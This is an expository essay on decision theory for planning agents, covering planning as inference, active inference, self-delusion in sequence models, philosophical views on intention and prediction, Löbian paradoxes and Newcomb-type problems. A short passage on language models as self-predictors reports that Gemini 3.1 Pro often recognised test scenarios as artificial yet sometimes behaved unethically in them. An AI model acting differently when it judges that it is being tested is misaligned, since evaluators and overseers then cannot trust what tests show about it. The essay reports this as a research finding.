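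The best policy is to leave the knob alone, wait somewhere else, and jump at the last moment. An agent using planning inference did this and earned 1. An agent using marginal MAP inference spent its first five actions turning the knob down and earned 0.33. It couldn't specify the final jump in advance, so it planned as if it would be unable to choose the right one when the time came. It replanned after every step, but none of its plans accounted for its ability to replan. A perfect MAP agent would average about 0.13.

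If nothing depends on chance, the agent knows in advance where it will be, and MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all give the same value. In 5,000 small random problems, an approximate version of planning inference chose better actions than the other methods when chance played a large part, but exact MAP and marginal MAP inference did better when chance played a small part. Finding the best fixed sequence of actions can also be harder than finding the best policy. In a standard Markov decision process, planning inference is tractable but marginal MAP inference isn't.

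### Inferring a whole policy

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) avoids optimism about luck by treating a complete policy as the unknown, instead of a series of actions and events. The method first averages each policy's reward over all chance outcomes, then takes the exponential of that average. The policy's probability is proportional to the result.

With the faulty server, accepting has an expected reward of −3.5, so its weight is e^−3.5, against e^4 for declining. The professor therefore accepts with probability about 1 in 1,800. Plain conditioning, which exponentiates the rewards before averaging them, gave 97.6%.

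Tolpin's program tests several candidate policies at once in a simulated world, where a bad policy can look good by luck. To prevent this, the program gives the same result to all candidates that take the same action in the same situation. Tolpin tried removing this rule in a small slippery grid, where taking the short route to the goal risked sliding into a swamp worth −5. The program mostly made the safe move away from the swamp when the rule was in place, but often took the short route without it.

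Inferring a policy also includes part of the commitment view. Suppose an agent can either stop and collect a reward of 1, or wait, which earns nothing and gives it an even chance of facing the same choice again. A policy of waiting applies every time the agent returns, so it always earns 0 in total. Tolpin's method gives stopping a probability of e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning gives it only about 0.55, because an agent that waits now may choose differently next time, and the method rewards that variety. In Tolpin's experiments, however, the finished program draws its actions from the averaged probabilities, so the policies it considers while planning are consistent, but its actions may not be.

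### Active inference and sophisticated inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues. It treats seeing, learning and planning as parts of a single inference process. The agent's goals are beliefs about the states it expects to reach, and the better an action serves these goals, the more probable the agent considers it.

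The agent compares plans by their expected free energy, where lower is better. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, define it as:

Expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the gap between where the plan is likely to lead and where the agent wants to be. Ambiguity is how unclear the agent's observations would be if it followed the plan, for example into a dark room. Novelty, which lowers the total, is how much the agent would learn about fixed but unknown features of the world. An agent that minimises the total therefore seeks information as well as good results.

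In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a three-armed game. Either the left or the right arm pays out and the other loses, and an agent that tries one of them can't switch. The middle arm pays nothing but indicates which of the others to choose. In their simulations, this cue was right 95% of the time.

Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1. Every fixed sequence of moves has an expected value of 0. For example, "middle, then left" is as likely to lose as to win. But the policy "middle, then whichever arm it indicates" wins with probability 0.95, so its expected value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An ordinary expected-value maximiser that compares policies would therefore also choose the middle arm first. Friston and colleagues' claim that the game confounds agents that follow ordinary decision theory is true only of agents that compare fixed sequences.

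An unsophisticated active inference agent chooses the middle arm simply because it is informative. A sophisticated one also works out what it would believe after seeing each possible indication, and what it would then do. It calculates the expected free energy of an action recursively:

G(action now) = risk and ambiguity of the next outcome + average G of the actions after it

The average covers the possible observations and the agent's own later actions, weighted by how likely it is to take them. This is the prediction view, and the agent forecasts its later actions by running its own decision rule ahead of time. The rule gives better actions a higher probability but doesn't always pick the best one. For example, with a temperature of 1, a later choice between options worth 1 and 0 is valued at 0.73, because the agent expects to take the better option 73% of the time. On the choice view,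 it would be valued at 1.

The forecast also reduces computation, because the agent can stop exploring a branch of the decision tree once it gives an action there too low a probability, for example below 1/16.

Friston and colleagues borrowed the word "sophisticated" from economics, where it means having beliefs about one's own or other people's beliefs. Their agent predicts how its beliefs will change. Strotz's problem was a change in preferences, which the agent doesn't predict unless the designer adds it to the model. A professor who used this calculation with her present preferences would be almost certain that she would write the review, since 10 is so much better than −5.

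Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested which parts of this method matter. Their Reactivity Maze adds a hidden goal to the game with the knob. An agent moves around a ring of five locations, and one of two of them is the goal. A cue reveals which one it is, but visiting the cue takes a step and then drops the agent at a random location. Finishing at the right goal with the knob at its maximum is worth 1, and finishing at the wrong place with the same setting costs 1. A safe exit is worth 0.33. They ran each planner 100 times:

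| Planner | Seeks information | Later actions can depend on what it finds | Visited the cue | Earned the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | no | yes | 0% | 0% |
| Planning inference | no | yes | 0% | 44% |
| Expected free energy, fixed sequences | yes | no | 55% | 12% |
| Expected free energy, actions inferred separately from states | yes | no | 100% | 1% |
| Expected free energy, actions and states inferred together | yes | yes | 100% | 98% |
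| Sophisticated inference | yes | yes | 100% | 95% |

The planner in the fourth row visited the cue every time but almost never used what it learned. It counted the information as valuable, but it couldn't plan different actions for different answers. Replanning after each step didn't help, just as it didn't help the agent that turned down its knob.

Of the last two planners, sophisticated inference searches a tree of possible futures, while the planner in the fifth row adjusts one large probability distribution over actions, states and the hidden goal. Despite these very different methods, their results are too close to separate with 100 runs each. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that what makes an agent sophisticated is a reason to look for information and a model in which its later actions respond to that information, rather than the tree search itself. *What Type of Inference is Active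 Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, proving that planning with expected free energy requires one correction to ordinary inference for choosing a policy and another for seeking information. In three grid worlds, the method with both corrections did better than versions that lacked either one.

### Mistaking your own actions for evidence

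An agent can also draw false conclusions from the record of its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) studies this problem in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models are the best-known example. When such a model generates text or actions, it predicts later items partly from its own earlier output.

Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer tells it that the menu is tacos. The chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers because it has treated its own guess as information about the menu.

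The main example is a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with each box equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns to predict the game by watching the expert, and it correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

Then the model has to play the game itself without being told where the prize is. It has seen the expert open each box half the time, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this action as it treated the expert's, it infers that the prize is in box 1 and predicts with certainty that it will win. It would have been equally certain of winning if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

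The mistake is to condition on the action when the model should intervene. Conditioning means learning that an action occurred, which is also evidence about whatever caused it. The expert's choice was evidence because the location of the prize caused it. Intervening means setting the action from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes and leaves only its effects. Researchers write an intervention as do(action):

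P(prize | open box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The model can still learn from what happens next. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, it can infer the prize is in box 2. A model that had conditioned on its own action would have assigned this result zero probability.

The delusion doesn't require a perfect expert. If the expert opens the right box nine times out of ten, a model that picks box 1 at random and conditions on that choice becomes 90% sure that the prize is there. If it chooses again before looking inside, it will probably choose box 1 again and become almost 99% sure, even though it has learned nothing about where the prize is.

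The same error can change a plan. Suppose half of all reviewers have a free week when an invitation arrives. Reviewers with a free week accept 90% of the time and always write the review. The others accept 10% of the time and always stall. So in the records, 90% of the people who accepted wrote the review. An agent that learned from these records gets an invitation but can't see its own calendar, so it has a 50% chance of being free.

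If the agent conditions on accepting, it puts its chance of writing at 0.9. Accepting then looks worth 15 × 0.9 − 5 = 8.5, more than the 4 it would get by declining, so it accepts. If it intervenes, its chance of writing stays at 0.5, because accepting an invitation doesn't free up time to write. Accepting is then worth only 2.5, so it declines. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree mainly about whether an agent should ever count its own choice as evidence about facts it can't affect.

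Conditioning on success can produce the same kind of delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that some programs plan this way, by assuming a desired result and predicting the actions that go with it. In the records, everyone who wrote a review had a free week, so an agent that assumes it will write one concludes that its week is free, even though it has learned only that it wants to write.

For longer interactions, Ortega and colleagues give this rule for choosing the next action:

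P(next action | do(past actions), past observations)

The agent conditions on everything it has observed and treats everything it has done as an intervention. One way to do this is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a guess about the hidden facts from its current beliefs, acts as the expert would if the guess were true, and updates its beliefs on the result. Under broad conditions, its behaviour gradually approaches the expert's.

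The agent needs to know what causes what to apply this rule. If somebody put the prize in a box only after seeing which one the agent chose, the choice could determine where the prize was. If the agent can see everything the expert based its decisions on, conditioning and intervening lead to the same predictions and there is no delusion. Rich observations can come close to this, for instance if a robot's camera clearly shows its task.

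Training can also teach a model the difference between conditioning on an action and intervening on it. Ortega and colleagues show that a model learns to condition when its training signal comes from what the expert actually did. It learns to intervene when it acts for itself during training and the signal comes from what the expert would have done in its place.

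## Decisions as beliefs about what one will do

Some philosophers think that deciding to do something is itself a way of coming to believe that one will do it, so the choice view and the prediction view only seem to be rivals. Others think choosing an act and predicting it are so different that nobody can do both at once. On their view, a person who is choosing between two acts can't say how likely she is to choose either.

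These claims mainly concern the act an agent is choosing now. A planner also has to make assumptions about acts it will choose later, and the two cases often need different answers.

### Two ways to mean "I will"

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1957 that "I am going to fail this exam" can have two meanings. A student who hasn't studied may be estimating her chances from the evidence. A student who plans to hand in a blank paper as a protest is expressing an intention, which she bases on her reasons for failing without needing to look for evidence that she will.

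Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, describes predictions and decisions as answers to two different questions. A player can ask whether she will lose a match, as anyone else could, and evidence about her opponent helps to answer that. She can also ask whether to lose it, which only she can settle. If she answers yes to either question, she expects to lose.

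A prediction can't take the place of a decision, even when you are certain of it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but that belief doesn't make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, the scientists also have to make you decide to walk.

### Intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs

Cognitivist philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. According to Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya go further and hold that the intention is that belief.

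Velleman holds that this kind of belief makes itself true. Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee, and you know that you will make whichever one you come to believe you will make. Either belief will then have good evidence behind it as soon as you hold it. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. You need evidence before forming a belief about tomorrow's weather, but you can settle what to believe about the drink by asking which one you would like.

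A self-fulfilling belief isn't always a decision, though. An insomniac's conviction that she will lie awake may keep her awake, but she hasn't decided to stay awake. Marušić and Schwenkler define an intention more narrowly, as a belief based on practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do). The insomniac's belief is based on her record of bad nights, so it isn't an intention.

Earlier evidence can still help predict a belief that makes itself true. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) imagine a coin with a statement printed on each face, one that the coin has landed heads and the other that it has landed tails. Whichever statement lands face up is true because it landed that way, but someone who knew that the coin was weighted could still have predicted the result.

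Rae Langton objected in 2003 that Velleman's agent has to make a leap of faith, because she must adopt her belief before she has evidence for it. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler reply that such beliefs don't need evidence in advance. An election forecaster's reasoning is supposed to discover facts that she doesn't control. But when an act is up to you, whether you do it depends on your reasoning about it, and that reasoning is supposed to make its conclusion true.

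### Deciding against the odds

Marušić and Schwenkler's main example is a marathon that allocates its places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but they think you should treat them differently. You can decide to run on condition that you get a place, but not on condition that you run, because whether you run is what you are deciding.

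They think you should take the evidence that you might drop out into account, because it shows how hard the task is and so may be a reason to join a training group or choose an easier goal. But they say you shouldn't use it to predict your own behaviour. Your plan can make an exception for an injured ankle, because that would be a reason not to run. You know you may also want to stay in bed, but your plan makes no exception for that because it wouldn't be a reason not to run.

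They also argue that expected-value planning gives you an incoherent view of the future, in which you will run and yet there is a 20% chance that you won't. But they accept that you may not know you will run. They compare you to someone who has done a long calculation correctly but often makes mistakes, and so can't be sure of the answer.

This uncertainty affects the rest of the plan. Suppose you have a place in the race and are deciding whether to book a nonrefundable $100 hotel room. The room is worth $110 to you if you run and nothing if you don't. If you treat running as settled, booking gains you $10. With an 80% chance of running, the room is worth $88 on average, so booking loses you $12 on average. The booking decision therefore requires you to use the evidence as a forecast, even if you also use it to decide how hard to train.

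Hieronymi likewise thinks that evidence of weakness can play both roles. She adds that being unreliable is different from finding something difficult. Writing the review on Thursday might be the easiest course open to Professor Procrastinate, but she is unreliable because she will change her mind when Thursday comes.

### Intending and doubting

People seem to be able to intend to do something while doubting that they will, which is hard to explain if an intention is a belief. In an example from Donald Davidson, a man presses hard with his pen because he intends to make ten carbon copies, but he isn't confident that the last one will be legible.

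A cognitivist can reply that the man only intends to try, or that he has a partial belief. Clark takes the middle position that intending always involves a belief, but the intention is not part of that belief. But the man still seems to lack the belief that Clark's account requires.

Whatever intentions are, a planner needs to keep track of its doubts about carrying them out. If the professor is certain she will write the review as soon as she intends to, she will agree to write it no matter how likely she is to stall, and she will see no point in binding herself to do it. So an agent that treats an intention to act later as certainty that it will act is in effect following the choice view.

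Doing this is much safer with a present act under the agent's direct control. The man with the pen can be certain that he will press hard, but not of the result.

### The betting argument

The opposite thesis is Spohn and Levi's claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. They hold that an agent shouldn't assign any probabilities to the acts it is currently choosing among. Their best-known argument uses bets. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a version that works as follows for a professor who has accepted the review and is now choosing between writing it, worth 10, and stalling, worth −5:

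1. An agent's probability for an event is the price it considers fair for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens.
2. If somebody offers the professor a bet on writing while she is choosing, she has four options. She can write or stall, and she can do either with or without the bet.
3. At any price below 1, her best option is to take the bet and write. For example, at a price of 0.9 this is worth 10.1, compared with 10 for writing without the bet. Her fair price is therefore 1.
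4. By the first premise, she is certain that she will write.
5. If an agent is certain that it won't do something, then doing it isn't one of its options. So stalling isn't an option for her.
6. The same reasoning applies to every choice. Only the best acts would ever be options, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out.
7. Principles of rational choice must sometimes rule something out, so the agent shouldn't assign these probabilities.

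In Spohn's simpler version, people judge a bet on their own act by how much they can gain, regardless of the odds. Suppose the professor has a present bias, so that when the day comes, writing is worth −10 to her and stalling −5. She will take a bet that costs 12 and returns 18 if she writes, and then write, because the gain of 6 makes writing her best option. She will turn down a bet that costs 4 and returns 6, because a gain of 2 isn't enough. Since she takes one bet and refuses the other at the same odds, no fair odds exist that could measure her probability of writing.

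Spohn also argues that an agent would have no use for probabilities of the act she is now deciding on. When the professor decides whether to accept the invitation, she considers how likely she is to write later, but not how likely she is to accept, because accepting is the act she is deciding on.

### Objections to the argument

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the first premise because a bet can change the event it is about. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying. His reluctance to pay a high price for that bet would not show that he had doubted all along that he would fall asleep. A bet on one's own choice interferes in the same way, since it gives one a new reason to choose that act.

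He also questions the later steps. A rational person need not be certain she will choose rationally. Someone who is certain she will order red wine is still able to order white, so white is an option in the ordinary sense.

The thesis also has odd consequences. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the thesis is right, he can't assign a probability to going, so he can't assign one to her worrying either. Yet he may have assigned both probabilities yesterday, before he started deliberating, and learned nothing since that would make him drop them.

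Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects to the third step. Being willing to both take the bet and write doesn't show that the professor would take the bet on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate unless he is sure he will change lanes. Levi replies that the professor controls both acts, so she has no such doubt. If she considers the bet on its own, she is no longer deliberating about whether to write.

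Levi also says that his argument was always conditional on the first premise. He allows that an agent could have some other kind of probability for its present options, as long as the agent doesn't use it to calculate expected values, but he thinks it would be useless. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could use it to save time by thinking less about options it is unlikely to choose.

James Joyce, a decision theorist, agrees with Spohn that the probabilities people assign to their own acts don't help to justify a choice. But he thinks these probabilities are needed to explain how people make choices, and that the betting argument shows only that they are hard to measure. In his model, a person becomes more confident that she will decide on an act as it looks better to her, and she has decided once she is certain. This is close to Velleman's account, since she makes the decision by forming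 a self-fulfilling belief.

Joyce also says that it is always a fallacy to argue "I am likely to do this, so I should". The philosopher Amanda Askell questions this in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). In her example, Bob enjoys doing the opposite of what anyone predicts, so a prediction about his behaviour gives him a reason to do the opposite.

Askell argues for a different limit on prediction, using the example of a man called Bob. A machine predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. If it shows Bob a probability of 50% or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if it shows him a lower probability, he does. So the machine can't show him an accurate prediction, even if it knows everything about him and nothing he does is random. The same would be true if Bob made the predictions himself. Unlike Spohn and Levi's thesis,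 this limit also applies to other people's predictions, but only when a prediction affects the predicted act.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

Liu and Price argue that the dispute over whether a person has probabilities for her own present acts is mostly about words. Frank Ramsey, who developed a theory of probability in the 1920s, defined a person's probabilities by the bets she would choose. In his system, a bet on her present act only adds a bonus to that act, so it does not measure her beliefs. Ramsey and Levi therefore say that she has no probability for the act until she has formed an intention, while Joyce says that she has one earlier because he counts the developing intention as a belief.

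It is also easy to design an agent that has probabilities for its present acts. Liu and Price imagine a person whose phone estimates what he is about to do from his past purchases and restaurant bookings. The agent has these probabilities if the phone counts as part of the agent, and may have none otherwise.

Joyce and Ramsey agree that someone choosing freely can set aside evidence about what she is likely to choose. Liu and Price explain this with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If somebody asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the weather rather than examining your own mind. Similarly, if somebody asks what you are going to do now, you think about which act is best.

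Spohn and Levi's thesis applies only to present acts. Ramsey allowed that a person can wonder whether she will keep something up, but only if she thinks of her future self as separate. According to Rabinowicz, Levi lets an agent predict its own later choices just as it predicts other people's. The prediction view requires only predictions about later choices, so it is compatible with the thesis.

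Rabinowicz points out that a careless betting argument would also rule out predictions about later acts. If the professor bets today that she will write next month, the bet gives her a new reason to write. He solves this by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, so it can't affect what she does. This doesn't work for a present act, because she has no time to forget the bet before she acts.

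Hieronymi disagrees on substance as well as wording. She thinks a person can keep a confident prediction in mind while making the decision it is about. Suppose your best friend is certain that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement. You believe that you will, but you haven't yet seen the reasons clearly enough to decide. As you come to see them, you don't need to forget what your friend said, and you might conclude that she knows you well.

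Hieronymi distinguishes being certain about an outcome from being unable to affect it. For example, you might have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal and be unable to change that chance. You may also be certain that you will adopt a child, even though it still depends on your decision.

Hieronymi concludes that Procrastinate's prediction is troubling because it conflicts with what Procrastinate thinks she should do, not because she relies on a prediction. A future whistleblower may decide to come forward partly because she is sure that her resolve will hold, and nobody would accuse her of avoiding a decision. Hieronymi suggests that Procrastinate make a side bet to raise the stakes for herself, or else decline. Bets can change what Procrastinate does, which makes them a poor measure of her intentions but a useful way to bind her.

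### The five-and-ten problem

A program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do before it has chosen. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows how this can go wrong even in a simple choice between $5 and $10. The agent wants as much money as possible and searches for proofs about what each act would lead to. If it proves that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

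The trouble comes from this statement, here called S: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true. In standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
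4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this.
5. A result in logic called Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", then it can prove S.

So S has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Everything the agent proved about taking the $10 is true, but only because it doesn't take the $10. Since it takes the $5, it never finds out what would have happened if it had taken the $10.

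An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, finding the expected value of taking it requires dividing by a probability of zero.

Several obvious repairs don't fully work. The agent could look for the shortest proof about either act, and in this simple case it would then take the $10. But if the world is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be the shortest. Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour avoids dividing by zero, but may make it misjudge the alternative. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because its circuits would be damaged, so it keeps turning left.

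The agent could also try each act at random from time to time. This can teach it what each act leads to, but only if it faces similar choices often enough.

Another known repair makes the program behave like Bob. If it proves that it won't do something, it immediately does it. A program that proves only true statements then can't prove in advance that it won't take the $10. This follows Spohn and Levi's advice by keeping the agent from predicting its act while it is still choosing.

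### The procrastination paradox

Proofs about later actions cause a different problem. Suppose a program has to write a review that has no deadline and is worth 10 whenever it arrives. Each day, the program writes the review unless it can prove that it will write it on a later day. It also trusts its own proofs, including those it will find in the future.

On Monday, the program considers what it will do on Tuesday. If it doesn't find a proof on Tuesday that it will write the review later, it will write the review that day. If it does find one, it can trust the proof, so it will write the review after Tuesday. It concludes that the review will get written after Monday either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never writes the review.

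Unlike the naive planner that kept putting off its job, this program has no present bias, and its goals never change. It goes wrong because it trusts its later self completely. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if this has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So no consistent program can have the general trust in its own proofs that the argument requires.

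If the program's system proves only true statements, the program will eventually write, because waiting forever would require a false proof every day. But the program can't prove that its own system proves only true statements, so it can't use that fact in its plans. *Embedded Agency* describes a related obstacle for an agent trying to rely on a more powerful successor.

A deadline removes the paradox because on the last day the program can't put off writing any further. A small penalty for each day of delay also removes it if the program compares the value of writing now with the value of waiting, since writing today is then best. A program that predicts its behaviour from its past actions, as Self-AIXI does, could detect that it had waited every day so far.

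### Language models as self-predictors

A proposal from 2026 applies the idea of self-fulfilling beliefs to language models. When developers connect a model to tools, some of the text it predicts has effects. For example, if the model predicts that the next text is a command to delete a file, it produces that command and the file is deleted. The proposal treats the model as an agent that acts by predicting its own behavior, without needing a reward function or fixed preferences.

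It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the agent holds it. "I will pick up the glass of water" is an action if believing it leads the agent to pick up the glass. A goal is an outcome that the agent expects and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. The sunrise isn't a goal, because it doesn't depend on the agent.

The main evidence for the proposal comes from tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. It often recognised that a scenario was artificial, but sometimes behaved unethically anyway. On the self-prediction account, it was continuing the story in the way that seemed to fit best. But it might instead have had ordinary preferences and thought that nothing it did in an artificial scenario mattered, so these tests don't show which explanation is right.

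A model also has to distinguish the beliefs it can make true by holding them from those it can't. The chatbots that promised a reminder without having a scheduler predicted an act they had no way to carry out. The fast-food chatbot that guessed "cheeseburgers" made the opposite mistake, treating its own output as evidence about a menu it couldn't affect.

The proposal has several acknowledged gaps. One is that its simple definition of an action also covers the results of actions, because an agent's belief that it will be less thirsty can make itself true by leading the agent to drink. The suggested fix is to count as actions only the smallest set of beliefs through which the agent produces all its other effects.

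Long-term goals are harder to explain. A child who dreams of an Olympic medal probably doesn't expect to win one, so by this definition winning isn't her goal, even if she trains for it every day. The proposal suggests treating such a goal as a stubborn bias towards one belief, so that her other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adjust to fit it. But it includes no full mathematical model of this. It also leaves open what happens when an agent contains several predictors whose predictions depend on one another.

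## When others predict the agent: Newcomb's problem and its relatives

Other people and programs can predict an agent too, and they may act on the prediction before the agent chooses. The agent's choice is then evidence about what they did, which the agent can no longer change. Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should take this evidence into account.

### One box or two

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already predicted this choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

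Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it isn't:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about. Taking a box can't change what is in it, so the agent uses the same probability of finding the million for both acts. With an even chance, the values are:

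One box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

Both boxes: 500,000 + 1,000 = 501,000

Whatever probability a causal agent assigns to the million being in the opaque box, it expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes, so it always takes both. Causal theory intervenes on the act instead of conditioning on it the way evidential theory does.

Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. People who favour one box point out that agents who take one end up far richer. People who favour both reply that the predictor is rewarding a disposition, and that by the time an agent chooses, the reward is already there or not, so taking both adds $1,000 either way.

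With these sums, an evidential agent takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that similar situations are common, for example when an employer judges whether an applicant is trustworthy. Someone predicting an AI system may even be able to read its source code.

They also describe a case that counts against evidential theory. Half of all agents have a parasite that costs them 10 units of utility and makes them fond of cats. Infected agents pet a kitten 80% of the time and healthy agents 20% of the time. Petting is worth 1 and doesn't cause infection.

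| | Pet the kitten | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 |
| Causal value | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

The evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about its health. Defenders of evidential theory often reply that a real agent would notice its fondness for the kitten. Once it knows about the fondness, petting gives it no further evidence about the parasite, so it can pet the kitten. This reply works only for agents that can observe their own inclinations.

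Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how well the agents that follow it do. By that standard, causal decision theory fails in Newcomb's problem and evidential decision theory fails in the kitten problem, so they accept neither as the final answer.

### Deciding before the prediction

Now suppose the agent can prepare before the predictor makes its forecast. Everitt and colleagues offer it a contract that costs $300,000 and fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The fine makes taking both worth $1,000 less than taking one, so an agent that signs will take one box. In their model the predictor knows this and puts the million in. A causal agent compares these values:

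Sign, then take one box: 1,000,000 − 300,000 = 700,000

Refuse, then take both boxes: 501,000

A causal agent signs the contract if it is offered before the prediction but refuses if it is offered afterward, because signing can no longer affect what is in the box. An evidential agent refuses at either time, since it already expects 990,000 without a contract.

The 501,000 figure is right only if the agent still gives the million an even chance. A causal agent that forecast its own behaviour would know that it would take both boxes and that the predictor would probably foresee this, so it would expect only 11,000 without the contract. If the predictor is also 99% accurate about agents that have bound themselves, the causal agent should be willing to pay up to 979,000 to bind itself to taking one box.

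A causal agent is time-inconsistent here, like the government on the flood plain, because its future choice can influence the predictor before the prediction is made but not afterwards.

A causal agent that can rewrite its own program has a reason to become one that takes one box, but only for predictions made after the rewrite. The agent would still take both boxes if the predictor had studied it before the rewrite.

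Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case poses the same problem with higher stakes. An agent is dying of thirst in the desert with no money on it. A driver who is good at predicting people will drive the agent to town only if he expects it to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once they are in town, he can't force the agent to pay.

Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 to the agent and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. Agents that would pay get 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 on average, and agents that would keep the money get 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. But once the agent is in town, paying costs it $1,000 and gains it nothing. A causal agent therefore keeps the money, so the driver usually leaves such agents in the desert.

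Evidential theory doesn't help this time. In town, the agent already knows that the driver rescued it, so paying would give it no further evidence of a good outcome. The toxin puzzle is similar because its reward also depends on what the agent will do and comes before the agent acts.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Under updateless decision theory, the agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to do, as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in an essay for MIRI, an AI safety research institute. The agent compares whole policies using the beliefs it had before it learned anything about its situation, then follows the best one. This is the commitment view, except that the agent doesn't need to have made the commitment. The best policy is to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to pay in the hitchhiker problem.

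Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob can't see her reactions, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob sets p at 0 and she loses nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so he sets p at 1 and she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always sets p at 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides a low card, even though she knows it is low and showing it would save her 25 cents.

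Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, focuses on the link between the choice and the prediction. A good predictor has to work out what the agent's decision procedure will produce, so the choice and the prediction are like two calculators' answers to the same sum. The agent therefore chooses the output that would be best if everything running this procedure, including the predictor's model, produced it.

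This separates Newcomb's problem from the case of the kitten. The predictor's model runs the agent's decision procedure, and the parasite doesn't. A functional agent can therefore take one box and also pet the kitten:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Hitchhiker, once in town | Kitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | both boxes | keep the money | pet |
| Evidential | one box | keep the money | leave alone |
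| Functional | one box | pay | pet |

### Objections to choosing a policy

In the philosopher William MacAskill's best-known counterexample to functional decision theory, an agent chooses between two boxes. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left box if it expected the agent to take the right one, and otherwise left the left box empty. The predictor makes only one mistake in 10²⁴ predictions. Taking the right box costs $100. The agent can see a bomb in the left box, but functional decision theory still recommends taking that box, even though the agent will burn to death.

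Always taking the left box looks good as a policy, because it saves the agent $100 with only a one in 10²⁴ risk of finding a bomb there. That risk is worth taking unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But the agent in the story can see the bomb, and it could pay $100 to save its life.

Defenders reply that a theory should be judged by how well its followers do across all the situations they might face, and that almost none of them will ever face this one. Some suggest treating the theory as advice about what to commit to, which leaves open whether each later act is rational. That makes the advice easier to accept, but an agent who follows it in this case still dies. This problem is close to Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice.

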